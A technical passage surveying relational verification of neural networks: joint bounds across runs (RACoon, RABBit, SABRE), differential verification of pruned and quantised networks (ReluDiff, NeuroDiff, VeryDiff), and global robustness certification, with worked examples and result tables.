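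With weight 1 on the first run and 0 on the others, G becomes a₁ − ε Σⱼ |L₁[j]|, which is that run's separate bound. Other weights can give a higher bound because coefficients from different runs can cancel inside the absolute value. For the two one-pixel bounds from the previous section, 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d with ε = 1, equal weights give 0.5 − |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.5, which proves that no single perturbation fools both runs.

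The two-input network shows why it matters to tune the slopes together. Write F₁ and F₂ for its two margins, as before, with ε = 6. If we tune each run alone, the best slope for the positive ReLU term in each margin is 0, and the linear bounds are

F₁ ≥ −1 + 0.111d₁ − 0.056d₂,

F₂ ≥ −9 − 0.75d₁ + 0.75d₂.

If we tune the runs together, the first line stays the same, but the best slope in the second run becomes 1, which gives

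F₂ ≥ −25 − 4.75d₁ + 2.75d₂.

| Tuning | First run alone | Second run alone | Both runs, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | −2 | −18 | −1.862 |
| Both runs together | −2 | −70 | −1.564 |

The slope of 1 is very poor for the second run on its own, but it gives a higher bound near the perturbations that are worst for the first run. The best weights, 0.980 and 0.020, cancel the coefficients of d₂ and almost cancel those of d₁.

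Triangles with a shared perturbation also gave −1.564 on this network. The tuned slopes make full use of the triangles, so RACoon gets the same result without a program with a variable for every neuron. RaVeN reached 0 here by bounding differences, which RACoon doesn't do. RACoon is therefore less precise than RaVeN on this network, although Suresh and colleagues write that it improves on RaVeN's scalability while keeping its precision.

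Banerjee and Singh saw the same effect on real image pairs. In four tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they first tuned each run separately and then shared the perturbation in a linear program. The bound stayed negative every time. On one MNIST network, for example, sharing the perturbation raised the bound only from −0.2 to −0.05. Joint tuning proved the property in all four tests.

### From joint bounds to a count of errors

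To bound the number of errors, RACoon first runs an ordinary single-run verifier and sets aside every run the verifier proves correct. This loses no precision, because a run that is correct under every allowed perturbation is also correct under the worst shared one. RACoon then searches for the worst shared perturbation on the remaining runs.

A string of 20 digits gives 1,048,575 groups of runs, which is still too many to examine. RACoon keeps at most about ten unproved runs, those that came closest to a proof, and tunes slopes only for small groups of them. Ten runs form 175 groups of up to three, for example. With more than two classes, each run also has several margins, and RACoon chooses greedily which combinations to tune. A mixed-integer program then combines all the linear bounds to count how many images the network must get right.

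Banerjee and Singh used 20 images at a time for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. These are some of their results:

| Property and network | ε | Separate | Input link | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy, ConvSmall, COLT | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, IBPSmall, IBP | 6/255 | 17% | 17% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, ConvSmall, standard | 1/255 | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| Errors in 20 digits, IBPMedium, IBP | 0.30 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
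| Errors in 20 digits, ConvSmall, COLT | 0.20 | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| Errors in 20 digits, ConvSmall, standard | 0.10 | 19 | 18 | 16 |

COLT is another robust training method. The largest gains over the input link were 16.5 points of accuracy on MNIST, 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 fewer errors in a string of 20. RACoon took under 8 seconds for 20 MNIST images and under 12 seconds for 10 CIFAR-10 images, even on the largest networks.

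Neither baseline in the table tuned its slopes or used branch and bound, so some of RACoon's gain may come from tuning slopes at all, rather than from tuning them together.

### Adding branches to linked runs

RABBit, the verifier of Suresh and colleagues, combines joint tuning with branch and bound. In their tests, they compared it with RACoon and with three complete single-run verifiers: α,β-CROWN, MNBaB and GCP-CROWN. Each test used 50 images that the network classified correctly without perturbation, and every verifier had 50 minutes in total. In the table, "α-CROWN" is single-run analysis with tuned slopes and no branching, and "best complete" is the highest result from the three complete verifiers. All figures are certified accuracies under a shared perturbation, in percent:

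| Dataset, network and training | ε | α-CROWN | RACoon | α,β-CROWN | Best complete | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, standard | 1/255 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, DiffAI | 5/255 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, SABR | 2/255 | 75.8 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, CITRUS | 2/255 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 83.6 |
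| CIFAR-10, ConvBig, DiffAI | 2/255 | 51.8 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 63.0 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, standard | 0.07 | 59.4 | 60.6 | 83.6 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, DiffAI | 0.13 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, SABR | 0.15 | 38.0 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, CITRUS | 0.15 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 74.6 |

(SABR is a certified training method.)

These results support the objection far more than RaVeN's do. α,β-CROWN does not use the link between runs, yet it beat RACoon in all nine rows, by 0.4 to 28.4 points. On the MNIST network trained with CITRUS, joint tuning raised α-CROWN's result by 3 points, while branching raised it by more than 31. Most of what α-CROWN missed on that network was approximation loss, which a stronger single-run verifier recovered.

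But complete single-run verifiers didn't close the whole gap. RABBit beat the best of them in every row, by 0.6 to 4.8 points. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with SABR, joint tuning alone added 2.4 points to α-CROWN's result and branching alone added at most 4.2, while RABBit, which uses both, added 8.2, more than the sum of the separate gains.

An earlier anonymous draft, *RABBit*, reported a largest gain of 6.2 points, on the CIFAR-10 network trained with DiffAI, where RABBit certified 59.8% and α,β-CROWN 53.6%. The published version gives the same 59.8% but adds a comparison with MNBaB, which reached 55.0%, so a better single-run baseline accounts for most of the drop in the largest gain from 6.2 to 4.8 points.

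RaVeN's lead over complete verifiers was larger than RABBit's, and the choice of tests probably explains much of this. In Suresh and colleagues' tests of RABBit, complete single-run verifiers certified between 55% and 84%, which left at most 45 points for any relational verifier to gain. In RaVeN's tests they certified 25% of the CIFAR-10 images and about 10% of the digits. RaVeN also bounds the differences between runs, which RABBit doesn't do. Neither comparison directly measures the separation loss, because both relational verifiers are incomplete and the true worst-case accuracy may be higher than their results.

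### How RABBit branches

RABBit uses two procedures, which Suresh and colleagues call strong bounding and strong branching. Strong bounding takes a group of runs and splits ReLUs anywhere in their product network. For each subproblem, it maximises the dual bound G over the weights, the slopes and the β's that represent the splits. If the result is at least 0 in every subproblem, no shared perturbation fools the network on every run in the group.

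The number of combinations grows quickly when the verifier splits several runs at once. Suppose there is time for 1,000 subproblems and the group has three runs. If the splits are spread evenly, joint branching divides each run into only about 10 cases, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Branching on the runs separately would allow about 333 cases per run.

Strong branching therefore works on one run at a time. It takes a linear bound from RACoon's joint tuning, keeps its coefficients fixed and uses branch and bound to raise its constant. For example, suppose two units both compute max(0, x) for the same x between −1 and 1. A lower line of slope 0.5 for one unit and the usual upper line for the other give a lower bound of −0.5 on their difference. Splitting on the sign of x shows that the difference is 0 in both cases, which raises the bound to 0 without changing its slope.

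Raising the constant this way gives one better line that is valid on the whole region, rather than a different line for each subproblem. This keeps the final mixed-integer program small. The branching does not use information from the other runs, but the coefficients already reflect the shared perturbation.

The final program has one variable zᵢ for each unproved image, which is 1 if the image counts as correct and 0 otherwise. For every group that strong bounding has proved, the program requires at least one of the group's variables to be 1. With three images, proofs for all three pairs give

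z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1, z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, z₂ + z₃ ≥ 1.

At most one variable can then be 0, so the network gets at least two of the three images right under any shared perturbation. The improved lines from strong branching add further constraints.

### Splitting on the difference between runs

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* presents a 2026 successor, SABRE, as a verifier for global robustness, where two nearby inputs must give similar outputs. SABRE starts with RaVeN's difference bounds. If these are too weak, it splits on a different condition, which is whether a chosen neuron's input is larger in the first run or the second.

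Splitting on the sign of the difference removes the slack that DiffPoly introduces when that sign is unknown. After the split, equal inputs to a ReLU can no longer give different outputs. SABRE is still incomplete, because knowing which run has the larger input doesn't determine whether the ReLU is on or off in either run.

The paper compares SABRE with a verifier that starts from RaVeN in the same way but splits individual ReLUs, much as RABBit does. The table gives the number of problems that RaVeN solved and the number that each kind of splitting added:

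| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | Added by splitting ReLUs | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

On CIFAR-10, the result depended on how far apart the two inputs could be. At a distance of 1/256, splitting ReLUs solved 16 additional problems and SABRE solved 5. At 3/256, splitting ReLUs solved 4 and SABRE solved 8. According to the paper, this network has many more unstable ReLUs than the others, and splitting on differences helps less when the differences are small. At small distances, approximation loss inside each run was probably the larger obstacle, and SABRE's splits don't address it directly.

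### Scaling limits

The computation required grows quickly as more runs are added. RaVeN scales so poorly with the number of runs that Suresh and colleagues compared RABBit with it only on sets of five images. RABBit handles sets of 50, but it applies its branching procedures only to the most promising unproved images, 10 on CIFAR-10 and 24 on MNIST.

Network size is another limit. Suresh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no deterministic verifier, relational or not, scaled to networks trained on very large datasets such as ImageNet. Scepter has since run DeepPoly, a single-run analysis, on a network with 13.6 million neurons. The largest network in SABRE's tests had 9,518 neurons. With time limits of seven minutes to two hours per problem, RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems.

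The exact mixed-integer encoding from the first section would remove both approximation loss and separation loss, but Suresh and colleagues report that even Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, struggles to verify small networks this way in a reasonable time. Current solvers' running time grows exponentially on hard instances, though nobody has proved that every exact method must take exponential time.

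## Two networks given the same input

Engineers often replace a trained network with a version that needs less memory or computation. Quantisation stores the weights, and often the neurons' values, with fewer bits. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons, and further training then changes the weights that remain. Tests on sample inputs can show that the new network usually agrees with the original, but they can't bound the disagreement over a whole region of inputs.

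One common condition requires two networks given the same input to produce outputs that differ by at most a fixed tolerance. Another, called top-1 equivalence, requires them to choose the same class. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that finding a counterexample to top-1 equivalence is NP-complete. The same was already known for the tolerance condition and for single-run verification, so in this sense comparing two networks is no harder than verifying one.

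### One neuron in each network

Suppose two networks both compute max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1. Their outputs are always equal, so the true difference is 0. DeepZ's ReLU rule encloses the first output in 0.25 + 0.5η₁ + 0.25η₂, where η₁ is the input's noise symbol and η₂ is the new one. With fresh symbols for the second run, the difference between the outputs is

0.5η₁ − 0.5η₃ + 0.25η₂ − 0.25η₄,

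which ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. Exact separate analysis would place each output between 0 and 1 and their difference between −1 and 1. So the error of 1.5 is 1 of separation loss plus 0.5 of approximation loss.

Both runs have the same input, so the second run can use η₁ in place of η₃. The first two terms then cancel, and the bound falls to 0.5, as it did for two such units within a single run. Zonotopes can therefore represent part of the relationship between two runs, although DeepZ doesn't use them that way.

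The remaining 0.5 comes from the ReLUs' own symbols, η₂ and η₄. Sharing them too would be sound here, because the units are identical and so have the same approximation error. When the weights differ, the errors generally differ too, so one symbol can't represent both.

A tighter shape for each ReLU doesn't help either. At x = 0, the triangle allows any output between 0 and 0.5, so the difference can still reach 0.5. Difference tracking removes the error because the two units' inputs differ by 0, and a ReLU gives equal outputs for equal inputs.

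### ReluDiff

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tried the same test on whole networks in *ReluDiff*. They merged two identical copies into a product network that output the difference between the copies' outputs, then used existing verifiers to try to prove that this difference was close to 0. DeepPoly could not prove it, however long it ran. ReluVal, which combines intervals with symbolic bounds and splits the input region, timed out after several hours. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

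ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and bounds the difference between their values. If a connection has weight w₁ in one network and w₂ in the other, and carries the values v₁ and v₂, then

w₁v₁ − w₂v₂ = w₁(v₁ − v₂) + (w₁ − w₂)v₂.

The first term on the right carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that this layer's weights cause. For example, suppose v₁ and v₂ are equal and lie between 0 and 10, and the weights are 0.50 and 0.49. The difference then lies between 0 and 0.1, whereas computing an interval for each network separately and subtracting them gives −4.9 to 5.

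A ReLU unit can be always on, always off or unstable, so a pair of units has nine possible combinations. If both are unstable, ReluDiff uses each unit's own range and the fact that a ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. It stores the result as two numbers, which discards how the difference depends on the input.

When the final bound is too wide, ReluDiff splits the input region and tries again. It chooses which input to split by estimating how strongly each affects the difference between the networks' outputs. Splitting an input that strongly affects both outputs would achieve little if it barely affects their difference.

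Paulsen and colleagues tested 49 networks, rounding their weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers to make the second version of each. They gave ReluVal and DeepPoly the merged networks, with up to 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems each tool proved:

| Test | Problems | Tolerance | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 142 | 0.05 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
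| MNIST, every pixel may move by 3 grey levels | 300 | 1 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST, three pixels may take any value | 300 | 1 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Activity recognition from phone sensors | 100 | 0.25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The activity-recognition network has only one hidden layer, of 500 units. ReluDiff proved all 100 problems for this network in 29 seconds, while the other tools used their full 50 hours without proving any.

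ReluVal can, in principle, overcome the loss by splitting the region until the ReLUs become stable. For one ACAS Xu property, this meant checking more than 66 million subregions, compared with about 66,000 for ReluDiff.

### NeuroDiff

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) improved the treatment of unstable ReLUs, partly by bounding the output difference with sloping planes instead of two fixed numbers. The planes keep some of the dependence on the input. If the input difference Δ ranges from a negative number L to a positive number U, the upper bound is U(Δ − L)/(U − L). RaVeN's DiffPoly later used the same bounds for this case.

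NeuroDiff also introduces a new symbol for the difference at some unstable neurons. If two later neurons both use that difference, part of its uncertainty can cancel when the network combines their values, much as shared noise symbols cancel in a zonotope. Extra symbols slow the analysis, so NeuroDiff adds a limited number and gives priority to the earliest layers, where errors have the most layers left to grow through.

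Paulsen and colleagues compare a small network with two hidden layers to a copy whose weights they rounded to whole numbers. Bounding each network separately puts the output difference between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff narrows this range to −3.11 to 2.56, adding sloping planes narrows it to −1.97 to 1.42, and adding one hidden symbol narrows it to −1.65 to 1.18.

The two improvements also work much better together on a real network. For an MNIST network with 4,096 hidden units, Paulsen and colleagues measured the average tolerance that one pass could prove when each pixel could move by 8 grey levels. The baseline, ReluDiff with better bounds for the individual networks, proved 3.80. New symbols alone reduced this to 3.77, sloping planes alone to 2.39, and the combination to 1.30. The symbols probably need the planes because fixed numerical bounds leave little dependence for later layers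 to cancel.

In another test on the same network, 21 randomly chosen pixels could take any value and the tolerance was 1. NeuroDiff proved all 100 problems in 17 minutes, while the improved ReluDiff proved 30 in 40 hours. With 24 free pixels, NeuroDiff proved 99 and the improved ReluDiff proved 1.

For ACAS Xu, the original tolerance of 0.05 is loose, because the scores only run from −0.5 to 0.5. At a tolerance of 0.01, NeuroDiff proved 138 of 143 problems, compared with 91 for the improved ReluDiff. (The paper's text gives a gain of 53, but the results in its table add up to a gain of 47.)

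### A zonotope for the difference

VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, extends difference tracking to zonotopes. It analyses each network with DeepZ's rules, starting from the same input symbols, and computes a third zonotope that encloses the difference between the two runs. This differential zonotope starts at 0 because the inputs are equal. The published version of RaVeN cannot compare two different networks, because it assumes that every run uses the same one.

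Let the next affine layer have weights W₁ and constants b₁ in the first network, and W₂ and b₂ in the second. If Δ is the old difference and y the value in the second run, the new difference is

W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

This is ReluDiff's rule with affine forms in place of intervals, and it introduces no error of its own. Errors from the analysis of the second run enter through y, but they are multiplied by the weight difference, so even poor single-run bounds add little error when the two networks have nearly the same weights.

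The rule for a pair of ReLUs depends on the state of each unit:

- **Both stable.** The difference follows exactly, as in DiffPoly.
- **One off, one unstable.** The difference is DeepZ's form for the unstable unit's output, with a minus sign if the unit is in the second network.
- **One on, one unstable.** Suppose the first unit is unstable, with input x. Since max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x), the difference is Δ + max(0, −x). VeryDiff applies DeepZ's parallelogram to max(0, −x) and adds the result to Δ.
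- **Both unstable.** VeryDiff encloses the output difference in a new parallelogram, as a function of Δ.

For the last case, let Δ range from L to U, with L negative and U positive. The new form is

λΔ + ν − μ + μ·η_new,

where λ = U/(U − L), ν = −UL/(U − L), and μ is half the larger of −L and U. The top edge is NeuroDiff's upper plane. The bottom edge has the same slope, because a zonotope has no way to represent two different slopes.

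These rules work only if each symbol has the same meaning in all three zonotopes. In the third case above, VeryDiff subtracts a multiple of the first run's form for x from the form for Δ. If a symbol from an earlier ReLU appears in both forms, its coefficients can partly cancel, but only if the analysis treats it as the same symbol in both. VeryDiff therefore keeps separate blocks of coefficients for the shared input symbols, for the ReLU symbols of each network, and for the symbols that arise in the differential zonotope. Athavale and colleagues explain that filling the missing blocks with zeros lines up the columns.

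The one-neuron example shows how the result depends on the weights. The first network still computes max(0, x), and the second computes max(0, wx):

| Bound on the output difference | w = 1 | w = 0.9 | w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZ, separate symbols | −1.5 to 1.5 | −1.4 to 1.45 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Exact separate analysis | −1 to 1 | −0.9 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| DeepZ, shared input symbol | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.55 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
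| Differential zonotope | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −2 to 2 |
| True difference | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | −1 to 1 |

For w = 0.9, the differential zonotope is about five times as tight as sharing the input symbol. For w = −1, it is looser than separate analysis. The input difference is then 2x, which ranges from −2 to 2, and the rule for two unstable units does not use the bounds of 0 and 1 on each output. Exact separate analysis loses nothing for w = −1, because the extreme differences occur when one output is 1 and the other is 0, and the inputs x = 1 and x = −1 produce these pairs.

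### VeryDiff's experiments

Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without the differential zonotope, allowing two minutes per problem. Both versions share the input symbols and split the input region when necessary, so the comparison measures what difference tracking adds to a shared input. These are the numbers of problems proved:

| Networks | Condition | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
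| ACAS Xu, 5 to 30% of neurons pruned | Tolerance 0.05 | 149 | 150 |
| MNIST, 5% of neurons pruned | Tolerance 1 | 23 | 352 |
| MNIST, 21% or 51% of weights pruned, then retrained | Tolerance 1 | 106 | 484 |
| MNIST, 5% of neurons pruned | Same class | 895 | 885 |
| MNIST, 21% or 51% of weights pruned, then retrained | Same class | 1,433 | 1,401 |

Tracking the difference between the two networks barely helps on ACAS Xu. Those networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input region works well, and even the version without a differential zonotope proved or refuted 301 of the 306 problems. An MNIST network has 784 inputs, far too many to split one by one.

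Teuber and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on product networks, using a single processor thread. It proved 121 of the ACAS Xu problems and, under the tolerance condition, 175 of the problems on MNIST networks with 5% of neurons pruned. VeryDiff proved 23 of those MNIST problems without difference tracking and 352 with it, so a strong general verifier can recover much of the loss. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples than VeryDiff on those MNIST networks (110 against 62), probably because it runs dedicated attacks.

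NeuroDiff's implementation checks only one output, so Teuber and colleagues compared it with VeryDiff on that easier condition. VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu problems, compared with 121 for NeuroDiff, and 457 MNIST problems, compared with 410. On the problems both tools solved, VeryDiff's median speedup was 43x for ACAS Xu and 4.5x for MNIST.

### When only the class matters

In the last two rows of that table, VeryDiff does slightly worse with difference tracking than without it. To see why, suppose there are two classes, A and B, and let m₁ and m₂ be the amounts by which A beats B in the first and second networks. Suppose also that the verifier has proved that m₁ − m₂ is at most 0.5. The first network chooses A whenever m₁ is at least 0, but the bound then guarantees only that m₂ is at least −0.5, so the second network might still choose B. The bound is useless here unless it is 0, and computing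 it takes time that VeryDiff could use to split the region.

VeryDiff still proved many of these problems without it. Within a small region around an image, both networks often predict the same class everywhere, in which case analysing each one alone is enough. Over larger regions, top-1 equivalence is usually false because pruning nearly always moves the boundary between two classes a little.

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition. The second network must agree with the first only where the first is confident. Classifiers usually derive confidence from the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the chosen class has a confidence of at least δ, its score exceeds every other score by at least

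ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

This lead is 0 for δ = 0.5, about 2.2 for δ = 0.9 and about 4.6 for δ = 0.99. In the two-class example, a confidence of 0.9 means m₁ is at least 2.2. If m₂ differs from m₁ by at most 0.5, it is at least 1.7, so the second network must also choose A.

With two classes, the required lead is equivalent to the confidence condition. With more than two, it also admits some predictions below the confidence threshold. For five classes and δ = 0.9, the chosen class can lead every other by 2.2 with a confidence of only 0.69. The proof remains sound, but VeryDiff may fail because of an input that the condition should have excluded.

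The tests used small classifiers of particle jets, a task from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, after pruning and retraining them. VeryDiff found counterexamples to 1,427 of the 1,600 problems. Of the rest, it proved 77 with the differential zonotope and 73 without, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. The differential zonotope mainly improved speed, by a factor of up to 677 at δ = 0.99. For one network at δ = 0.9, VeryDiff finished in 300 seconds with the differential zonotope, but without it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes.

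The advantage shrank again as δ approached 1. Very few inputs meet such a strict threshold, and the property becomes easy to prove without tracking differences.

### When the networks differ more

Teuber and colleagues compared pairs of rice-grain classifiers whose weights differed by varying amounts. Difference tracking gave a median speedup of more than 100 times when the absolute weight differences added up to less than 20. The speedup was smaller when the weights were further apart, and when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two. Depth probably matters because each layer adds its own approximation errors and passes on the earlier ones.

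Quantisation can also change a network a great deal. Besides changing the weights, it may round the neurons' values to whole numbers and cap them at a maximum. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) analyses such networks with separate zonotopes for the original and quantised versions. It uses DeepZ's ReLU rule for the original and introduces a similar rule for the quantised version that handles rounding and capping in one step.

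They compared the results with QEBVerif, a verifier that tracks differences using symbolic bounds. The tests covered ten ACAS Xu networks, quantised to 6, 8 or 10 bits. The table gives the average width of the bounds on the output difference:

| Radius of the input region | Separate zonotopes | Separate, with extra constraints | Difference tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
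| 13/256 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19/256 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The extra constraints include the two that reduce each unstable ReLU's parallelogram to a triangle. They reduce only the approximation loss, because the two networks are still analysed independently.

Separate analysis gives tighter bounds than difference tracking on the two smallest regions. Neither network's output varies much there, so little is lost by ignoring that the inputs are equal. At a radius of 6/256, going from 6 to 10 bits narrows the difference-tracking bound from 34.3 to 2.8, but it narrows the separate bound with constraints much less, from 5.1 to 3.7. At 19/256, the separate bounds hardly change with the number of bits. Their width comes almost entirely from how much each network's output can vary over the region, so they give very little information about the quantisation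 error.

Plain zonotopes took about 0.002 seconds per problem and difference tracking took 0.56, so running both and keeping the tighter bound would take almost no longer than difference tracking alone. But even the smallest average width in the table is large for these networks. ReluDiff's tolerance of 0.05 on ACAS Xu corresponds to a width of 0.1, although it applied to a much milder change in the weights.

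Debbas and colleagues also tried sharing the input symbols. In the one-neuron example, this removed two thirds of the error. In their tests, it barely changed the average width, which was 361.18 with sharing and 361.11 without. The largest regions dominate this average, and after six hidden layers most of the width there probably comes from symbols the ReLUs add, which sharing the input doesn't affect. The shared version also has to approximate the rounding of the input, which loosens the bounds slightly on small regions.

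Pruning whole neurons raises a different problem, because it leaves some neurons in the original network without counterparts. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) fills each gap with a dummy neuron that always outputs 0. The difference at that position is then the original neuron's entire output, so removing a neuron that can output 10 introduces a difference of up to 10. Quantisation tends to disturb a network's internal workings less. *MUC-G4* (2025), which reuses parts of the original network's proof to verify the compressed version, reports that quantised networks largely preserve which ReLUs are on and off, whereas pruning can weaken the similarity between neurons.

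Li and colleagues also relax the requirement that the two networks agree within the tolerance on every input. Their tool, SimCert, tracks differences as NeuroDiff does, but then bounds the share of inputs on which the networks stay within the tolerance. In one of their examples, the input x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. A worst-case verifier fails because the lower line reaches −0.54 at x = −1. But that line is below −0.5 only when x is below about −0.56, so the networks agree within the tolerance on at least about 78% of inputs. SimCert's general formula, which uses the variance of the two lines, guarantees only 23.6% here, and an older formula that ignores the variance guarantees 13.9%. With one input variable, the exact share is easy to work out by hand, but with hundreds of variables,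 a formula like SimCert's is much quicker to evaluate than the exact share.

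## Robustness over the whole input space

In a small region, neither output varies much, so separate analysis can still give a useful bound on their difference, as it did for some quantised networks. It loses this advantage for global robustness, which compares two runs of one network on inputs that differ by at most ε in every entry but can lie anywhere in the input space. One version of the property requires the two outputs to differ by at most a fixed tolerance, and another requires both inputs to get the same class.

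Here each run's input can be anywhere in the input space, and ε limits only how far apart the two runs' inputs can be. A verifier that analyses each run separately does not use that limit, so its bound is the same whether ε is 0.1 or one millionth.

### A bound that ignores ε

The small network from the first section outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. This equals x₁ + max(x₁, x₂). If each input changes by at most ε, then x₁ and max(x₁, x₂) each change by at most ε, so the output changes by at most 2ε.

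DeepZ bounds the output between 0 and 2.5, so its bound on the difference between two outputs is 2.5. Exact separate analysis gives a bound of 2. For ε = 0.1, the true maximum difference is 0.2, so DeepZ's bound is too high by 2.3, of which 0.5 comes from approximation and 1.8 from analysing the runs separately.

Linking the inputs of the two runs helps, but not enough. DeepZ represents the output as 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25 + 0.25η, where η comes from the unstable ReLU. If the inputs of the two runs differ by d₁ and d₂, the outputs differ by 1.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ plus a term that can be as large as 0.5 however small ε is, because each run has its own η.

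Difference tracking removes it. The unstable unit's input differs between the runs by d₁ − d₂, which lies between −2ε and 2ε. NeuroDiff's sloping bound limits the difference in the unit's output to at most 0.5(d₁ − d₂) + ε. The stable unit adds d₁ + d₂, so the total is at most 3ε.

| Analysis | Bound on the output difference | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZ, each run alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
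| Exact, each run alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepZ, linked inputs | 0.5 + 2ε | 0.7 | 0.502 |
| Difference tracking | 3ε | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| True maximum | 2ε | 0.2 | 0.002 |

### Cutting the space into cells

A single-run verifier can recover some dependence on ε if we cut the input space into small boxes and analyse each box separately. Two nearby inputs may lie on opposite sides of a cut, so neighbouring boxes have to overlap by ε. On a box with sides of length s, the small network's output varies by at most 2s. To get within a factor of two of the true bound, we need s = 2ε. This takes 9 boxes along each axis (81 in total) for ε = 0.1, and 999 along each axis (almost a million in total) for ε = 0.001.

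The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 9 boxes along each axis, a network with five inputs needs 59,049 boxes, one with 16 inputs needs about 2 × 10¹⁵, and one with 561 inputs needs a 536-digit number of boxes. A verifier can use fewer boxes by splitting only where the bounds are weak, but cutting each of 561 inputs once still gives about 10¹⁶⁹ boxes. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) raise this objection to methods that divide the input space into regions in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*. They also reject estimates from a dataset or random samples, because such estimates guarantee nothing about the inputs in between.

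### Interleaving two copies of the network

The exact mixed-integer program for two linked runs connects the two copies of the network only at the inputs and outputs, and it is too slow to solve for most networks. Approximating each copy is faster but loses most of the relationship between the copies' hidden layers.

Wang and colleagues therefore add variables for the difference between the copies at every hidden neuron, before and after its ReLU. They keep the usual ReLU constraints for one copy and, for the other, use the sloping bounds that relate a ReLU's output difference to its input difference.

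The example network computes max(0, h₁ − h₂), where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5x₁). The inputs range from −1 to 1, and ε is 0.1. The table compares two approximations. The layer-by-layer method solves for the exact range of each hidden unit and passes only those ranges to the next layer. The other replaces each ReLU with a triangle.

| Analysis | Bound on the output difference | Multiple of the true maximum |
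|---|---|---|
| Exact, each run alone | 1.25 | 6.3 |
| Layer by layer, copies linked at the input | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Triangles, copies linked at the input | 1.34 | 6.7 |
| Layer by layer, interleaved | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Triangles, interleaved | 0.275 | 1.4 |
| True maximum | 0.2 | 1 |

(For triangles linked at the input, Wang and colleagues print a range of −2.85 to 1.5, or 10.9 times the true one. That can't be right, because the same analysis places each output between 0 and 1.44. Solving the linear program gives 1.34.)

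For a single run near (0, 0), the same two approximations overestimate the output range by only 20% and 15%. They work well for local robustness but fail over the whole input space because they lose the link between runs.

Wang and colleagues first tested small networks that predict cars' fuel consumption. With 16 hidden neurons, the exact solver Reluplex took eight hours and the interleaved method took one second. With 64, neither Reluplex nor an exact mixed-integer program finished within a day, while the interleaved method took 50 seconds. The interleaved bound was 13 to 40% too high where the exact answer was available.

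The largest network, an MNIST classifier with 5,824 hidden neurons, took 3.5 hours to analyse. For one of its outputs, the method proved that a change of 2/255 in every pixel could move the score by at most 1.521. An attack on the dataset's images moved it by 0.519, so the true maximum lies between these figures.

A bound on the output difference is directly useful when the output is a measurement. Wang and colleagues studied a simulated car that uses a camera and a neural network to estimate its distance from the car ahead. They calculated that the controller stays safe if the estimate is off by no more than 0.14. The network's error on clean images was at most 0.073, and they proved that a perturbation of 2/255 adds at most 0.057, for a total of 0.130. But 0.073 is only the largest error on a dataset, so the safety argument as a whole still depends on testing.

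*A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (2022) presents a successor, GROCET, which uses branch and bound on a GPU. It gave much tighter bounds in similar time on networks with 1,400 to over 10,000 hidden neurons.

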